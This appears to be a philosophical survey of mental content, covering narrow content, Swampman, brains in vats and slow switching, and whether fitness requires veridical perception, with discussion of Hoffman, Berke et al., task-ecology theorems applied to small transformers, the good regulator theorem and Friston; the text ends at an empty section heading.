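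Fodor still held that thoughts are about things. When he thinks that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games, he is thinking about Roberts, presumably because of some causal connection between them. In principle, a second kind of psychology could study such connections. But Fodor thought nobody would ever manage it, partly because it would have to wait until scientists in other fields had worked out what all the things we think about really are.

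One argument for classing mental states by their form is that predicting what people will do requires knowing how they represent things. Suppose John wants to meet a certain woman who he thinks lives in Latvia, when in fact she lives next door. John wants to meet the woman next door, but we shouldn't expect him to ring her doorbell, because he thinks of her as living in Latvia. This is right, but it doesn't establish internalism, because how John represents her may itself depend on his surroundings, for example on which country he learned to call "Latvia".

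### The argument from causal powers

In 1987 Fodor gave a more direct argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out in three premises. The first is that mental states cause behaviour because of their content. The second is that what a thing has the power to cause depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings. The third is that broad content, the kind that differs between Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth, does not depend only on intrinsic properties. Fodor concluded that mental states must also have narrow content, which exact duplicates always share.

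There are good reasons to accept the second premise. The lake can affect what Oscar does only by affecting his eyes, nerves and brain. We also normally compare things' powers under the same conditions. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his counterpart gets XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other used to get. Following Stephen Stich, *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* gives the resulting rule for psychology: a person's history and environment matter only so far as they affect her internal physical states.

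An obvious reply is that the two men behave differently. Oscar reaches for water, and his counterpart reaches for XYZ. The description "reaching for water" already refers to the environment, so a theory that explains that behavior should refer to the environment too.

Fodor answers this in a footnote to his 1980 paper. Every action has many true descriptions, and no theory explains it under all of them. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Mr Darcy, she insults the man she will marry. A theory of what goes on in her head should explain her rudeness, but it needn't explain why the man she insulted was her future husband. Fodor bets that behaviour will turn out to be systematic under descriptions that leave out the environment.

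This is a fair answer, and Fodor added to it in 1991. Being a planet is a relational property, and it helps explain why something follows an elliptical path. Fodor argued that broad content isn't explanatory in this way, because it is logically connected to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An action counts as reaching for water, and not for XYZ, partly because a thought about water caused it. If we avoid this by describing the outcome in purely physical terms, as H2O arriving in Oscar's stomach, then it is H2O that arrives because H2O was in the tap.

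Tyler Burge rejects the second premise. He agrees that causes act locally but denies that we therefore have to classify them without mentioning anything else. An organ physically just like a heart might have the function of pumping waste in some other creature. Even if a surgeon could successfully swap the two organs, a biologist could still reasonably say that only one of them is a heart, because biologists identify an organ's powers by what it does in its normal surroundings.

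Burge seems to be right that a science may classify things this way. Whether psychology should depends on what psychologists want to explain, and they want to explain more than single movements. Clayton and Dickinson, for example, recorded where their scrub jays searched rather than which muscles they used, and found that the birds went to places where they had hidden food worth eating. This result would be hard even to state without mentioning the birds' surroundings and history. So the argument from causal powers allows a psychology that classes duplicates together but doesn't rule out other kinds. By 1995 Fodor himself had given up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

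### What duplicates would share

A better reason for wanting narrow content comes from Saul Kripke's story of Pierre. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he would express by saying "Londres est jolie". He then moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and comes to believe what he would express by saying "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. His two beliefs have contradictory broad contents, yet he hasn't reasoned badly and couldn't discover the contradiction just by thinking. It is natural to say that the two beliefs present the city in different ways, and that Pierre's rationality depends on those ways. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, but replies that how Pierre takes it to be may also depend on his surroundings.

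Perhaps narrow content is a description. Oscar and his counterpart might both be thinking of the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here, and the words "around here" make this description refer to a different liquid on each planet. But the words "liquid" and "lake" may also have broad content, and so may the words we would use to replace them.

Ned Block suggested that a thought's role in reasoning determines its content. If someone who believes P and believes Q tends to infer P*Q, and someone who believes P*Q tends to infer P and to infer Q, then "*" presumably means "and". This works well for "and", but it is less clear that the inferences people make about cows could determine that their thoughts are about cows. And if every inference counts, any change of belief changes what all of a person's words mean.

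Fodor's own proposal in 1987, which Stephen White had anticipated, was that narrow content is a rule that takes us from an environment to a broad content:

environment in which the thought was acquired → what the thought is about

Oscar and his counterpart share a rule that gives H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. One problem is that the rule has no correctness condition of its own. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, Oscar's thought that it is full of water would be false and his counterpart's would be true, so the rule they share can't be true or false. Such a rule may be only an ingredient of content.

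We can derive a correctness condition from the rule. Suppose Oscar thinks that a beaker contains water. He is right if he learned the word from XYZ and the beaker contains XYZ, or if he learned it from H2O and the beaker contains H2O. He is wrong if he learned it from H2O and the beaker contains sulphuric acid. Oscar can accept this without knowing any chemistry, so the condition seems to capture how things are from his point of view. It is called a "diagonal proposition" because it runs down the diagonal of a table with the possible environments along both sides.

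Block and Stalnaker object that we first have to say what must stay the same when we imagine Oscar's thought in another environment. If it is only a string of symbols in his brain, then in some environments that string means that dogs have fur. If it is the broad content, we exclude Twin Earth, which we wanted to include. If it is the narrow content, we have assumed what we were trying to define. David Chalmers asks instead which complete hypotheses about the world would make it rational to accept the thought, so he doesn't have to start from the thought as it occurs elsewhere. If you discovered that the stuff in the lakes had always been XYZ, you would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. The thought that there is water in the lakes therefore fits that hypothesis. This is probably the best account of narrow content available, but it relies heavily on facts about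 what a thinker ought to conclude, and an internalist still has to explain how those facts depend only on what is inside her.

### Experience as the source of content

Another group of internalists would say that this discussion should start from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness grounded in the subjective, experiential side of mental life. Horgan and Tienson (2002) oppose the common view that pains and colour sensations have a feel but aren't about anything, while beliefs are about things but have no particular feel. When a red ball seems to roll towards you, it is hard to see how you could have exactly that experience without its seeming to you that something round is approaching.

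One argument for narrow content has two premises. The first is that some content depends only on what experience is like. The second is that what experience is like depends only on what is inside the subject. Together they imply that some content depends only on what is inside the subject.

Philosophers dispute both premises. Some externalists hold that experience itself depends on the environment. Others accept the argument for seeing a ball but doubt that it covers the belief that the bakery shuts on Mondays, which doesn't seem to have much of a feel. Horgan and Tienson, among others, reply that conscious thoughts have a distinctive feel. Even if they are right, Oscar and his counterpart could have the same experiences at every moment of their lives, so experience can't explain why one man thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ. The argument supports a kind of content that the two men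 share, but it doesn't show that they share all their content.

### The same cases for every view

Fodor dismissed the two-bitser as irrelevant, but the other theories can be applied to it. If the owner's profit is the standard of success, state Q is about quarter-balboas from the first coin in Panama. Dennett, following Millikan, asks why the device is there. If the Pepsi franchise-holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection, even if nobody has reset the counter. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but once someone notices that it is useful and keeps it for that reason, its later states are about quarter-balboas.

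Donald Davidson invented the best-known case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes what seem to be articles on interpretation. Davidson concludes that it doesn't recognise the friends, since it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, sets this passage beside another story of molecules that come together by accident.

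It is easy to accept that Swampman can't recognize or remember anything. You can't remember your father if you never had one, just as you can't be divorced if you never married. It is much harder to accept that he has no other mental content. If he sees a truck coming and jumps out of the way, a strict historical theory implies that he doesn't even mistakenly think there is a truck, because nothing in him has the function of representing anything. On Shea's theory, though, Swampman could acquire functions quite soon, by learning or just by staying alive.

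Interpretive theorists disagree about Swampman. He is exactly as predictable from the intentional stance as Davidson was, so on Dennett's definition he is a believer at once. Enactivists disagree about him too. He is alive and keeps himself going, which is enough for Di Paolo, but Hutto and Myin hold that basic minds depend on a history that he lacks.

Philosophers mostly use the brain in a vat to raise doubts about knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains. If you can't rule out that you are a brain wired to a computer, it is unclear how you know that snow is white. The question here is what the brain would be thinking about, and the answer depends partly on how long it has been in the vat.

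Suppose someone removed Oscar's brain last night. This morning it seems to him that there is a cup of coffee on the table. Millikan would say that his belief is about coffee and is false, which is surely right. Dennett would agree, since an interpreter can easily explain the mistake: Oscar has lived among coffee cups for years and doesn't know about the operation.

No such explanation is available for a brain that has always been in the vat. A setting in the computer's memory regularly causes its coffee experiences, and the same setting determines whether it gets a coffee taste when it tries to take a sip. A charitable interpreter might well conclude that its coffee thoughts are about the setting and are mostly true. Putnam similarly argued that if such a brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words don't refer to brains or vats, because it has never encountered either.

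Defenders of phenomenal intentionality find this very hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example in which aliens build a structure identical to your brain, and a computer keeps the two alike for a long time. These defenders find it obvious that the structure would have experiences just like yours and share many of your thoughts. The example doesn't quite isolate the effect of being in a vat, because a brain built by aliens also has no ancestors. A brain grown in a vat from human cells would still have a visual system that evolution shaped for seeing things, and Neander, for one, could say that some of its states represent shapes.

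The last case is about a part of a creature that, like Marr's filter, could serve either vision or hearing. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, borrows a detailed example from Martin Davies. One creature has a component, the visex, that works out the shape of a surface from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system has a physically identical component, the audex, that works out some property of sounds. If we swap them, both creatures behave as before and nothing inside them works differently.

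Egan concludes that the visex and the audex perform the same computation, but that an interpreter should give them different contents because they serve different tasks. So the content changes as soon as we make the exchange, although the component and its computation stay the same. Fodor and Burge had both assumed that a mental state couldn't lose its content and remain the same state. If Egan is right that this assumption is false for computational states, Fodor can be right about how psychology should classify them and Burge about their contents.

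The exchange is awkward for historical theories. On these theories, the visex's ancestry gives it the function of representing surfaces, so after the exchange it misrepresents a surface every time its new owner correctly hears something. A defender can say that the function belongs to the whole auditory system and that whatever part is in that position inherits it. This gives a more sensible verdict, but the part's content then no longer comes from its own history.

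Few philosophers have discussed all of these cases, so some of the verdicts below are what their principles imply, not what they have said.

| View | Two-bitser in Panama | Swampman | Brain new to the vat | Brain always in the vat | Visex moved to an auditory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism | No content of its own in either country | Shares Davidson's narrow content | Keeps its narrow content | Shares the narrow content of a normal duplicate | Same computation; the owner's thoughts don't change |
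| Success semantics | About quarter-balboas at once, if profit is the standard | Has beliefs at once, if his desires have content | About coffee if the desire is still for coffee; otherwise about the computer | Probably about the computer | About whatever now makes its owner's actions succeed |
| Selected function | Changes when someone chooses or keeps it for the new job | No content at first; may acquire some by learning | About coffee, and false | Depends on where the brain came from and what it has learned | About surfaces by its own history; about sounds by its position |
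| Enactivism | Not an agent in either country | Di Paolo: makes sense of his world at once. Hutto and Myin: no basic mind at first | Depends on whether the brain and its supports form a living whole | Same as for the new brain | No mind of its own in either place |
| Interpretation | Depends on its use; no deeper fact | Dennett: a believer. Davidson: no thoughts | About coffee, and mostly false | About the computer, and mostly true | Same computation, different gloss |

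### How long a move takes

The table groups these theories by school, but the verdicts depend more on which period each theorist considers. Millikan, Davidson, and Hutto and Myin look to the past. Di Paolo looks to what a system is doing now. Success semantics is also based on the present if it defines the content of desires by what would satisfy them now. Internalists consider only the inner state.

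If a system's content depends on its history, a system that moves to a new environment should keep its old content for a while and then change. Burge introduced a case of this kind, now known as slow switching, in 1988. Oscar moves to Twin Earth without noticing. When he first asks for water there, he is thinking of H2O, and he is wrong about what is in his glass. After enough years of drinking, washing in and talking about XYZ, his "water" thoughts come to be about XYZ, though nobody has said how many years this takes. Emigrants' words can change in a similar way, as when an American in London starts to mean fries by "chips".

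Content may also depend on other people. In another of Burge's examples, a man who doesn't know that arthritis affects only joints falsely believes that he has it in his thigh. In a community where doctors used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, an exact duplicate of him would have a different belief, which might be true. If the original man moved to such a community, his thoughts would presumably change when he started to rely on its doctors to settle what he meant, possibly much sooner than they would change because of a difference in chemistry.

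Fodor ridiculed this sort of vagueness in Dretske's attempt to derive content from learning. On Dretske's theory, a creature can be wrong only after its state has finished acquiring a meaning, and Fodor objected that nothing clearly marks when that happens. Dretske could reply that there are borderline cases. A wrist bone gradually became the panda's "thumb", and no one supposes that there was a first panda whose wrist bone had the new function. The two-bitser changes suddenly only because a franchise-holder can decide what it is for, and no one makes such decisions in evolution.

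Borderline cases are tolerable, but Oscar has a more serious problem than not knowing when the content of his thoughts changed. Suppose that after twenty years on Twin Earth he reasons that he swam in water as a boy, that there is water in this glass, and that he therefore once swam in the kind of stuff in this glass. If his memory is still about H2O, he has used "water" in two senses and could not have discovered the mistake by reasoning more carefully. If his memory has changed along with his other thoughts, it is now a false memory of swimming in XYZ. Burge accepts that people can't always tell whether two of their thoughts have the same content. He holds that Oscar still knows what he is thinking at each moment, because the thought "I am thinking about water" is automatically about whatever his "water" thoughts are about. His critics reply that to know this, Oscar must be able to rule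 out that the thought is about XYZ, which is a real possibility for someone who has moved between planets.

A theory that counted only present fit would avoid the waiting period, since content would change on arrival, but it would have trouble accounting for the errors we expect from a creature in the wrong place. When Oscar's brain has just arrived in the vat, his coffee beliefs already guide his "actions" successfully in the computer's world, so they would be true on such a theory. Similarly, a hotel guest who wakes in the dark thinking she is at home may turn left for the bathroom and find it there, even though she is wrong about where she is. Success semantics can account for her error because the same belief would make other actions fail, such as phoning for a taxi to her own address. It can account for an error in Oscar's brain only if his desire is still for coffee, and it is hard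 to see why it would be unless the content of that desire depends on his past. The appeal to other actions may also be unavailable for a creature that can do only two or three things.

Historical theories deal well with error because they take their standard from the past, which a present failure can't change. But the past doesn't always give a definite standard. Dennett imagines a tribe whose word "glug" applies to an explosive gas in their marshes, all of which has so far been methane. If we showed them acetylene and they called it "glug", nothing in their history would settle whether they were mistaken, because the word could have been for methane or for explosive gases of that general kind. Dennett concludes that it had no definite meaning in this respect. Historical theories also imply that Swampman, who jumped out of the way of the truck, had no idea it was coming. Millikan can accept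 this implication if the theory is good for everyone else, since there are no Swampmen. But people's confidence that he saw the truck doesn't seem to come from a mistaken guess about his ancestry.

Internalism gives the most natural verdict on Swampman and has no trouble with slow switching, but it doesn't explain how an inner state comes to be about a particular thing. Fodor (1980) imagines two lakes called Lake Erie. Two people who live beside different ones each think "Lake Erie is wet", and nothing in their heads need differ. Yet if one of the lakes dried up, one person could be wrong and the other right. Their experiences don't determine which lake each is thinking about, since two lakes can look the same. So most internalists allow that a thought also has broad content, which depends on which lake the person has lived beside. That seems sensible, but if we take one of these people to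 the other lake while she is asleep, internalists too have to say whether her thought the next morning is about the lake in front of her or the one she left.

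## Whether fitting an environment requires representing it accurately

The hotel guest who thought she was at home found the bathroom by luck. Perhaps a whole species could get by in the same way, with perceptions that serve it well but are nearly always wrong. If so, it would be hard for relational accounts to derive the standard for accuracy from success, because perceptions would regularly succeed without being accurate. We also couldn't infer from an animal's flourishing that it perceives its surroundings accurately.

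### Useful false alarms

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that biological success and accuracy are different norms. Suppose, for example, that a rabbit runs whenever it hears a rustle. If it runs, it loses a mouthful of grass, worth 1 unit. If it stays when there is a fox, it loses 100 units. It should then run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1%. If there is a 2% chance that a typical rustle is a fox, 49 out of 50 alarms are false, but the rabbit is still better off running every time. A detector that responded only when a fox was more likely than not would give fewer false alarms, but the rabbit would soon be killed.

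Burge concludes that natural selection favors traits for their practical benefits, and that accuracy is not a practical benefit. Vicente explains in *Burge on representation and biological function* that Burge does think perceptual systems have the function of representing accurately, but denies that this function reduces to any biological one. Burge holds that we learn what perceptions represent from perceptual psychology, which already treats them as accurate or inaccurate.

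Vicente finds Burge's arguments unconvincing, and the rabbit example doesn't refute Millikan. The rabbit's alarm, like the beavers' splashes, can get its correctness condition from the few occasions when it saved lives, no matter how many other alarms were false.

The rabbit raises a different difficulty for her. Its alarm might mean "fox", which would make it nearly always false, or "at least a 1% chance of a fox", which would make it nearly always true. The same ancestors survived for the same reasons on either reading. So we can't use the rabbit to show that useful perceptions are often inaccurate until we decide what the alarm represents, and we don't seem able to decide that from its usefulness alone.

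### Hoffman's interface theory

Burge accepts that perception is often accurate, even if selection doesn't favour accuracy for its own sake. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive psychologist, thinks that selection works against accuracy. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains his view with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose the frog can have only four different percepts of a pool. It would do better to use them to distinguish four levels of suitability for its eggs than four levels of salinity. A pool that is slightly too fresh would then look the same as one that is slightly too salty.

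Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files may appear side by side in a folder although the computer stores them in distant parts of the disk, and a display that showed their real locations would hinder the user. He applies the comparison to people as well as frogs, and suggests that even space and time may belong to our interface rather than to the world.

Hoffman and his colleagues supported this view with simulated evolution. Each artificial agent started with a random mapping from resources to percepts and then chose among resources with different payoffs. Agents that collected more had more descendants, which inherited their mappings with occasional mutations. After many generations, mappings that grouped resources by payoff dominated the population, and those that kept the resources in their real order had effectively died out.

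They later added a mathematical proof in a 2021 paper by Prakash and others. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), the proof compares two animals with the same sense data. A "truth-first" animal estimates the most likely state of the world and acts on that estimate. A "fitness-first" animal uses the data only to get the highest payoff, and always drives the truth-first animal to extinction.

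When the rabbit hears a rustle, there is most likely no fox, so a truth-first rabbit stays where it is. It dies because it discards the 2% chance of a fox before deciding what to do, not because it has a true belief. A rabbit that kept track of how likely each state was, and then weighed the payoffs, would run just as the fitness-first rabbit does. The proof therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, which is a rather poor strategy for a truth-seeker too. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* argues more generally that "fitness needs truth" in the case of vision, which needs accurate internal models, though short cuts may be enough for some other tasks.

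As Dalla Riva reports in *Between Interface and Truth*, Prakash and colleagues proved in 2020 that payoffs for a single task rarely preserve structures such as the order of quantities, and that the chance of this approaches zero as the number of world states grows. Suppose three quantities are ranked by payoff at random. In two of the six possible rankings, payoffs steadily rise or fall with the quantities. With ten quantities, this happens in only 2 of 3,628,800 rankings. The result is correct, but payoffs in nature aren't random in this way. Two pools that differ slightly in salinity, for example, will usually be about equally good for eggs.

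The advantage of an interface also depends on limited capacity. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, describes a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task of naming the first digit. One encoding groups 00 with 01, and 10 with 11. It carries one bit of information about the world and always gives the right answer. Another groups 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states separate. It carries 1.5 bits on average, but a system using it can only guess when the state is 00 or 10, so it is right 75% of the time overall.

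The second encoding loses because it preserves the wrong distinctions, not because it carries extra information. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also show that adding distinctions to an encoding, without removing any, cannot lower the best score it allows, provided the additions use no extra resources. So a frog with unlimited percepts could represent every level of salinity and still choose pools as well as Hoffman's frog. His argument works only if percepts are limited in number or use up resources, as is presumably the case.

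Even if we grant that, the interface frog may not get anything wrong. Hoffman counts a perceptual system as veridical if it preserves the structure of some part of the objective world, such as the order of salinities. The frog fails that test. But if its percept means "good for my eggs", the percept is accurate whenever the pool is good for its eggs. Gibson would say that the frog perceives an affordance, and a pool's suitability for eggs is as real as its salinity. To show that the frog misrepresents the pool, Hoffman would need a theory on which its percept is about salinity, and a theory that bases content on success is unlikely to have that result.

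The psychologist Barton Anderson made a different objection in 2015, which Dalla Riva takes up. An animal often has to correct a shortage or an excess. A frog in unsuitable water can't work out whether to look for fresher or saltier water if its percept means only "bad". It has to distinguish water that is too salty from water that is too fresh, even when both are equally bad for its eggs. So a frog that has to act on its situation, as well as judge it, already has more than one use for its percepts.

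### What happens when goals multiply

Berke and colleagues tested this idea using the same kind of simulation as Hoffman. Suppose the frog also eats larvae that are most nutritious in fresh water. An interface that makes very fresh and very salty pools look alike helps the frog choose where to lay eggs but is bad for choosing where to eat, while an interface designed for eating would be bad for choosing where to lay. A frog with only one way of seeing pools needs one that serves both purposes.

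The simulations had 11 resources in a fixed order, from smallest to largest. An agent saw each resource as either red or green. Its perceptual system counted as veridical if the colour changed at most once along the order, as when 1 to 5 looked red and 6 to 11 looked green. If the middle resources looked green and both ends looked red, it counted as nonveridical. About 99% of all possible systems were nonveridical, as were about 99% of those in the starting population.

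Each generation had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 100 choices. For each choice, an agent faced between 2 and 11 resources and a payoff function that gave the value of each resource for the current task. The agent calculated whether red or green resources had the higher average value under that function, then took a resource of that colour. An agent's colours stayed fixed even when the task changed between choices. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching.

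Berke and colleagues tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. With only one payoff function, the most common system at the end was veridical in 8% of simulations, which roughly reproduces Hoffman's result. That share was 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Many of the 2,000 randomly chosen tasks were very similar, so the result may still be relevant to animals with fewer but more varied goals. In a second set of simulations, the experimenters used just two tasks and varied how much their payoff functions overlapped. Veridical systems won in about 10% of simulations when the overlap was over 99%, in 91% when it was about 50%, and in all of them when it was about 10%.

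The simulations assume that an agent's goals can't change how things look to it. If hunger could make red and green swap places for a frog, the frog could have one interface for eating and another for laying eggs. Berke and colleagues think that human perception is mostly inflexible in this way. In the Müller–Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. Some psychologists had reported that people wearing heavy backpacks see hills as steeper. But the effect vanished in a later study that gave participants another explanation for the backpacks, which suggests that the earlier participants had been guessing what the experimenters wanted. Other psychologists still dispute the claim that perception is mostly inflexible, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on it.

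Berke and colleagues conclude that people see the world as it is, though perhaps dung beetles don't. This is too strong, because the typical winner in their simulations could tell only the smaller half of the resources from the larger half. The resources' order mattered because the payoff functions were fairly smooth, so neighbouring resources had similar values. They acknowledge that order would have been useless if payoffs had varied randomly from one resource to the next. Their simulations support the narrower claim that a perceptual system with many jobs comes to preserve structure that matters to those jobs. This claim doesn't extend to structure that makes no difference to them.

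### Which distinctions a task ecology preserves

Two preprints by Dalla Riva turn this conclusion into a theorem. *Between Interface and Truth* covers organisms, and recovers Hoffman's result as the single-task case and Berke and colleagues' result as the many-task case. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the argument to systems that predict text.

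Both start with a finite set of world states, each with a probability. A world state might be a kind of weather or the layout of a room. An encoding gives each world state a code and merges two states if it gives them the same code. A task ecology is the distribution of tasks a system faces. For a language model, a task is a context (the text so far) from which it has to predict the next token. Each world state makes some tokens more likely than others in a given context.

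Two world states are equivalent in a task ecology if they give the next token the same probabilities in every context that occurs there. Dalla Riva calls an encoding "ecologically veridical" if it merges only equivalent states. It may merge these because no task in the ecology depends on the difference between them.

The theorem gives the price of merging. A predictor's loss is its average surprise at the next token, where its surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Some loss is unavoidable, because text is partly random even if you know the state of the world. Excess loss is what the encoding adds for someone who makes the best possible use of it:

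excess loss = average over contexts of the sum over codes of (probability of the code × Jensen–Shannon divergence among the states with that code)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much probability distributions differ from one another. To calculate it, we mix the next-token distributions of the merged states, weighting each by its state's probability. We then take the entropy of the mixture, which measures how uncertain the next token is, and subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions. The result is zero if all the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so excess loss is zero if and only if the encoding is ecologically veridical.

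In a simple example, three states are equally likely: drizzle (A), downpour (B) and sunshine (C). The only context is "The ground is", and the next token is always "wet" in A and B and "dry" in C. Merging A and B adds no loss, because the next token is the same in both. If we merge B and C instead, their shared code comes up two-thirds of the time, and "wet" and "dry" are then equally likely. The mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, while each state on its own has an entropy of zero, so the excess loss is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 bit.

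We can now add a second context, "The river is", which is as common as the first. The next token is "high" in a downpour and "low" in drizzle or sunshine. Merging A and B still loses nothing in the first context, but it loses 2/3 bit in the second, an average of 1/3 bit. The weather and the encoding haven't changed, but the encoding is no longer ecologically veridical because the task now includes predicting the river's level.

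A system may also have to pay for keeping states separate. Dalla Riva represents this with a penalty, β, for each bit of information in the encoding. Splitting two groups of states is then worthwhile only if

average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups > β × entropy of the split

When A and B share a code, telling them apart takes 1 bit. The average divergence between them is 1/2 bit, since it is zero in one context and 1 bit in the other, so they should stay separate if β is below 1/2. If questions about the river made up only 1% of contexts, the average divergence would be 0.01 bits, and even a small penalty would make it better to merge them. On this model, the first distinctions to be lost should be those that rarely affect predictions or affect them only slightly, even though a rarely used distinction could be the one needed to save the bridge.

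All this assumes that one encoding serves every task. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) meets this condition if its parameters stay the same between tasks. If a developer fine-tunes a separate copy for each task, Hoffman's argument applies to each copy separately. Dalla Riva also points out that prompts can't make a frozen model distinguish two states that it treats alike in every context. This is true almost by definition, because "encoding" here means the pattern of differences in the model's outputs, not its inner activations.

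The theorem is sound, but it concerns distinctions between states of the world rather than accuracy in this report's sense. The encoding is a function of the world's actual state. It may give drizzle and a downpour the same code, but it never gives a downpour the code for sunshine unless it has merged the two. The encoding can therefore be coarse without ever misrepresenting the world.

Ecological veridicality also doesn't determine what a code is about. If drizzle and downpour share a code, the code might mean "drizzle or downpour", "wet ground", or "rain". An ecologically veridical encoding could even have given H2O and XYZ the same code in 1750, although on Putnam's view Oscar's word "water" applied only to H2O. Knowing exactly which distinctions a system preserves therefore doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

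### Experiments on small transformers

Dalla Riva tested the framework on a very small transformer modelled on Andrej Karpathy's teaching program, microgpt. In most of the experiments, the world states were languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. In finite examples computed from these texts, the excess loss matched the Jensen–Shannon term exactly. This equality is a theorem, so a mismatch would have meant a mistake in the calculation.

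The trained networks are a stronger test of the framework. Models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did even worse on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an unknown script. Different models also disagreed more as the text became less familiar. The framework predicts these results, because training doesn't determine how a network treats distinctions that never mattered during training. But almost any account of learning predicts that a network will do badly with unfamiliar text.

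One experiment used programs in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets. Dalla Riva varied the share of training code that kept its brackets from none to all, and did not label whether a passage's brackets balanced. The experiment measured how much better the models predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002, effectively zero, for models trained without brackets. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had them and to 0.78 when all of it did.

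In a simulated population of training recipes, those whose models did better on this test left more descendants. The average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. A companion experiment added explicit labels for balance to some of the training text, and the loss in predicting the label fell from 25.6 to 0.19 as the share of labelled text increased. (Post-training may likewise reward distinctions that matter little for predicting text.)

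So training to predict the next token can make a model sensitive to a pattern that nobody labelled. It is less clear that the models track whether brackets balance, because shuffling the brackets also creates odd local sequences, such as an opening bracket where a closing one usually goes. A model could respond to these without counting anything.

Dalla Riva doesn't claim that production models behave the same way. The theorem describes the best possible encoding and the best possible use of it, but doesn't show that ordinary training finds either. Dalla Riva also says in the preprint that preserving the right distinctions doesn't amount to honesty or understanding.

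### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to reach a stronger conclusion from weaker assumptions. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. For example, the weather and the setting of a boiler determine the temperature of a house. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible.

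Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable overall by always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome. So if a regulator already makes outcomes as predictable as possible, all its responses to a given state must have the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them without any loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

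The theorem uses "model" in a very thin sense. A paperweight holds a sheet of paper in place whatever the wind does. Its response is the same for every wind, which counts as a mapping from winds to responses, but you can't learn anything about the wind by looking at it. The theorem also has an odd measure of success, the predictability of the outcome, by which a boiler that reliably freezes the pipes would succeed. And it lets the regulator respond directly to the complete state of the system, which no animal can do.

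John Wentworth made similar criticisms in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proposed a stronger version of the theorem. His regulator gets only partial evidence about the system and has to store a summary of that evidence before it receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the best summary must preserve everything the evidence implies about how likely each state of the system is. Such a summary is a much better candidate for a model. Like Berke and colleagues' result, this one requires many possible goals and a summary fixed before the regulator receives its goal, so a regulator with one unchanging goal needs to store much less.

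### Does an organism model its niche by staying alive?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston draws a similar conclusion about living things. An organism survives only in a narrow range of conditions, so if it is to survive, it must mostly avoid sensory states that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. A fish out of water, for example, is in a surprising state. An organism can't calculate this surprise directly, but Friston argues that we can describe it as reducing a quantity that is never smaller, called variational free energy:

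free energy = surprise + gap between the organism's estimate of what is outside it and the best estimate given its senses

The "estimate" is a probability distribution that we associate with the organism's inner states. The gap is never negative, so an organism can lower its free energy by improving the estimate or by acting to avoid surprising states. Friston concludes that an organism both has a model of its niche and is one, in its body as well as its brain.

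The argument assumes that the organism tends to return to a characteristic range of states. It also assumes a boundary, called a Markov blanket, made up of the states through which the organism senses and acts. Once we know the state of this boundary, knowing what is inside must not help us predict what is outside. Martin Biehl and colleagues (2021) and Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) argue that some key steps in the mathematics fail in general or hold only for a narrow class of systems.

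Even where the mathematics works, the word "model" probably adds little. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam will gradually fall into step, because each slightly moves the beam. The state of one then carries information about the other, and we could describe each clock as estimating what its neighbour is doing. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld used this case in 2018 to support an ecological interpretation, on which free energy measures how well an organism is attuned to its niche, and we needn't think of the brain as a scientist testing hypotheses about the world. This is probably the best interpretation of the theory, but it makes the claim that a well-adapted organism is a model of its niche much less exciting, because being a model in this sense is little more than fitting the niche.

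### World models recovered from behaviour

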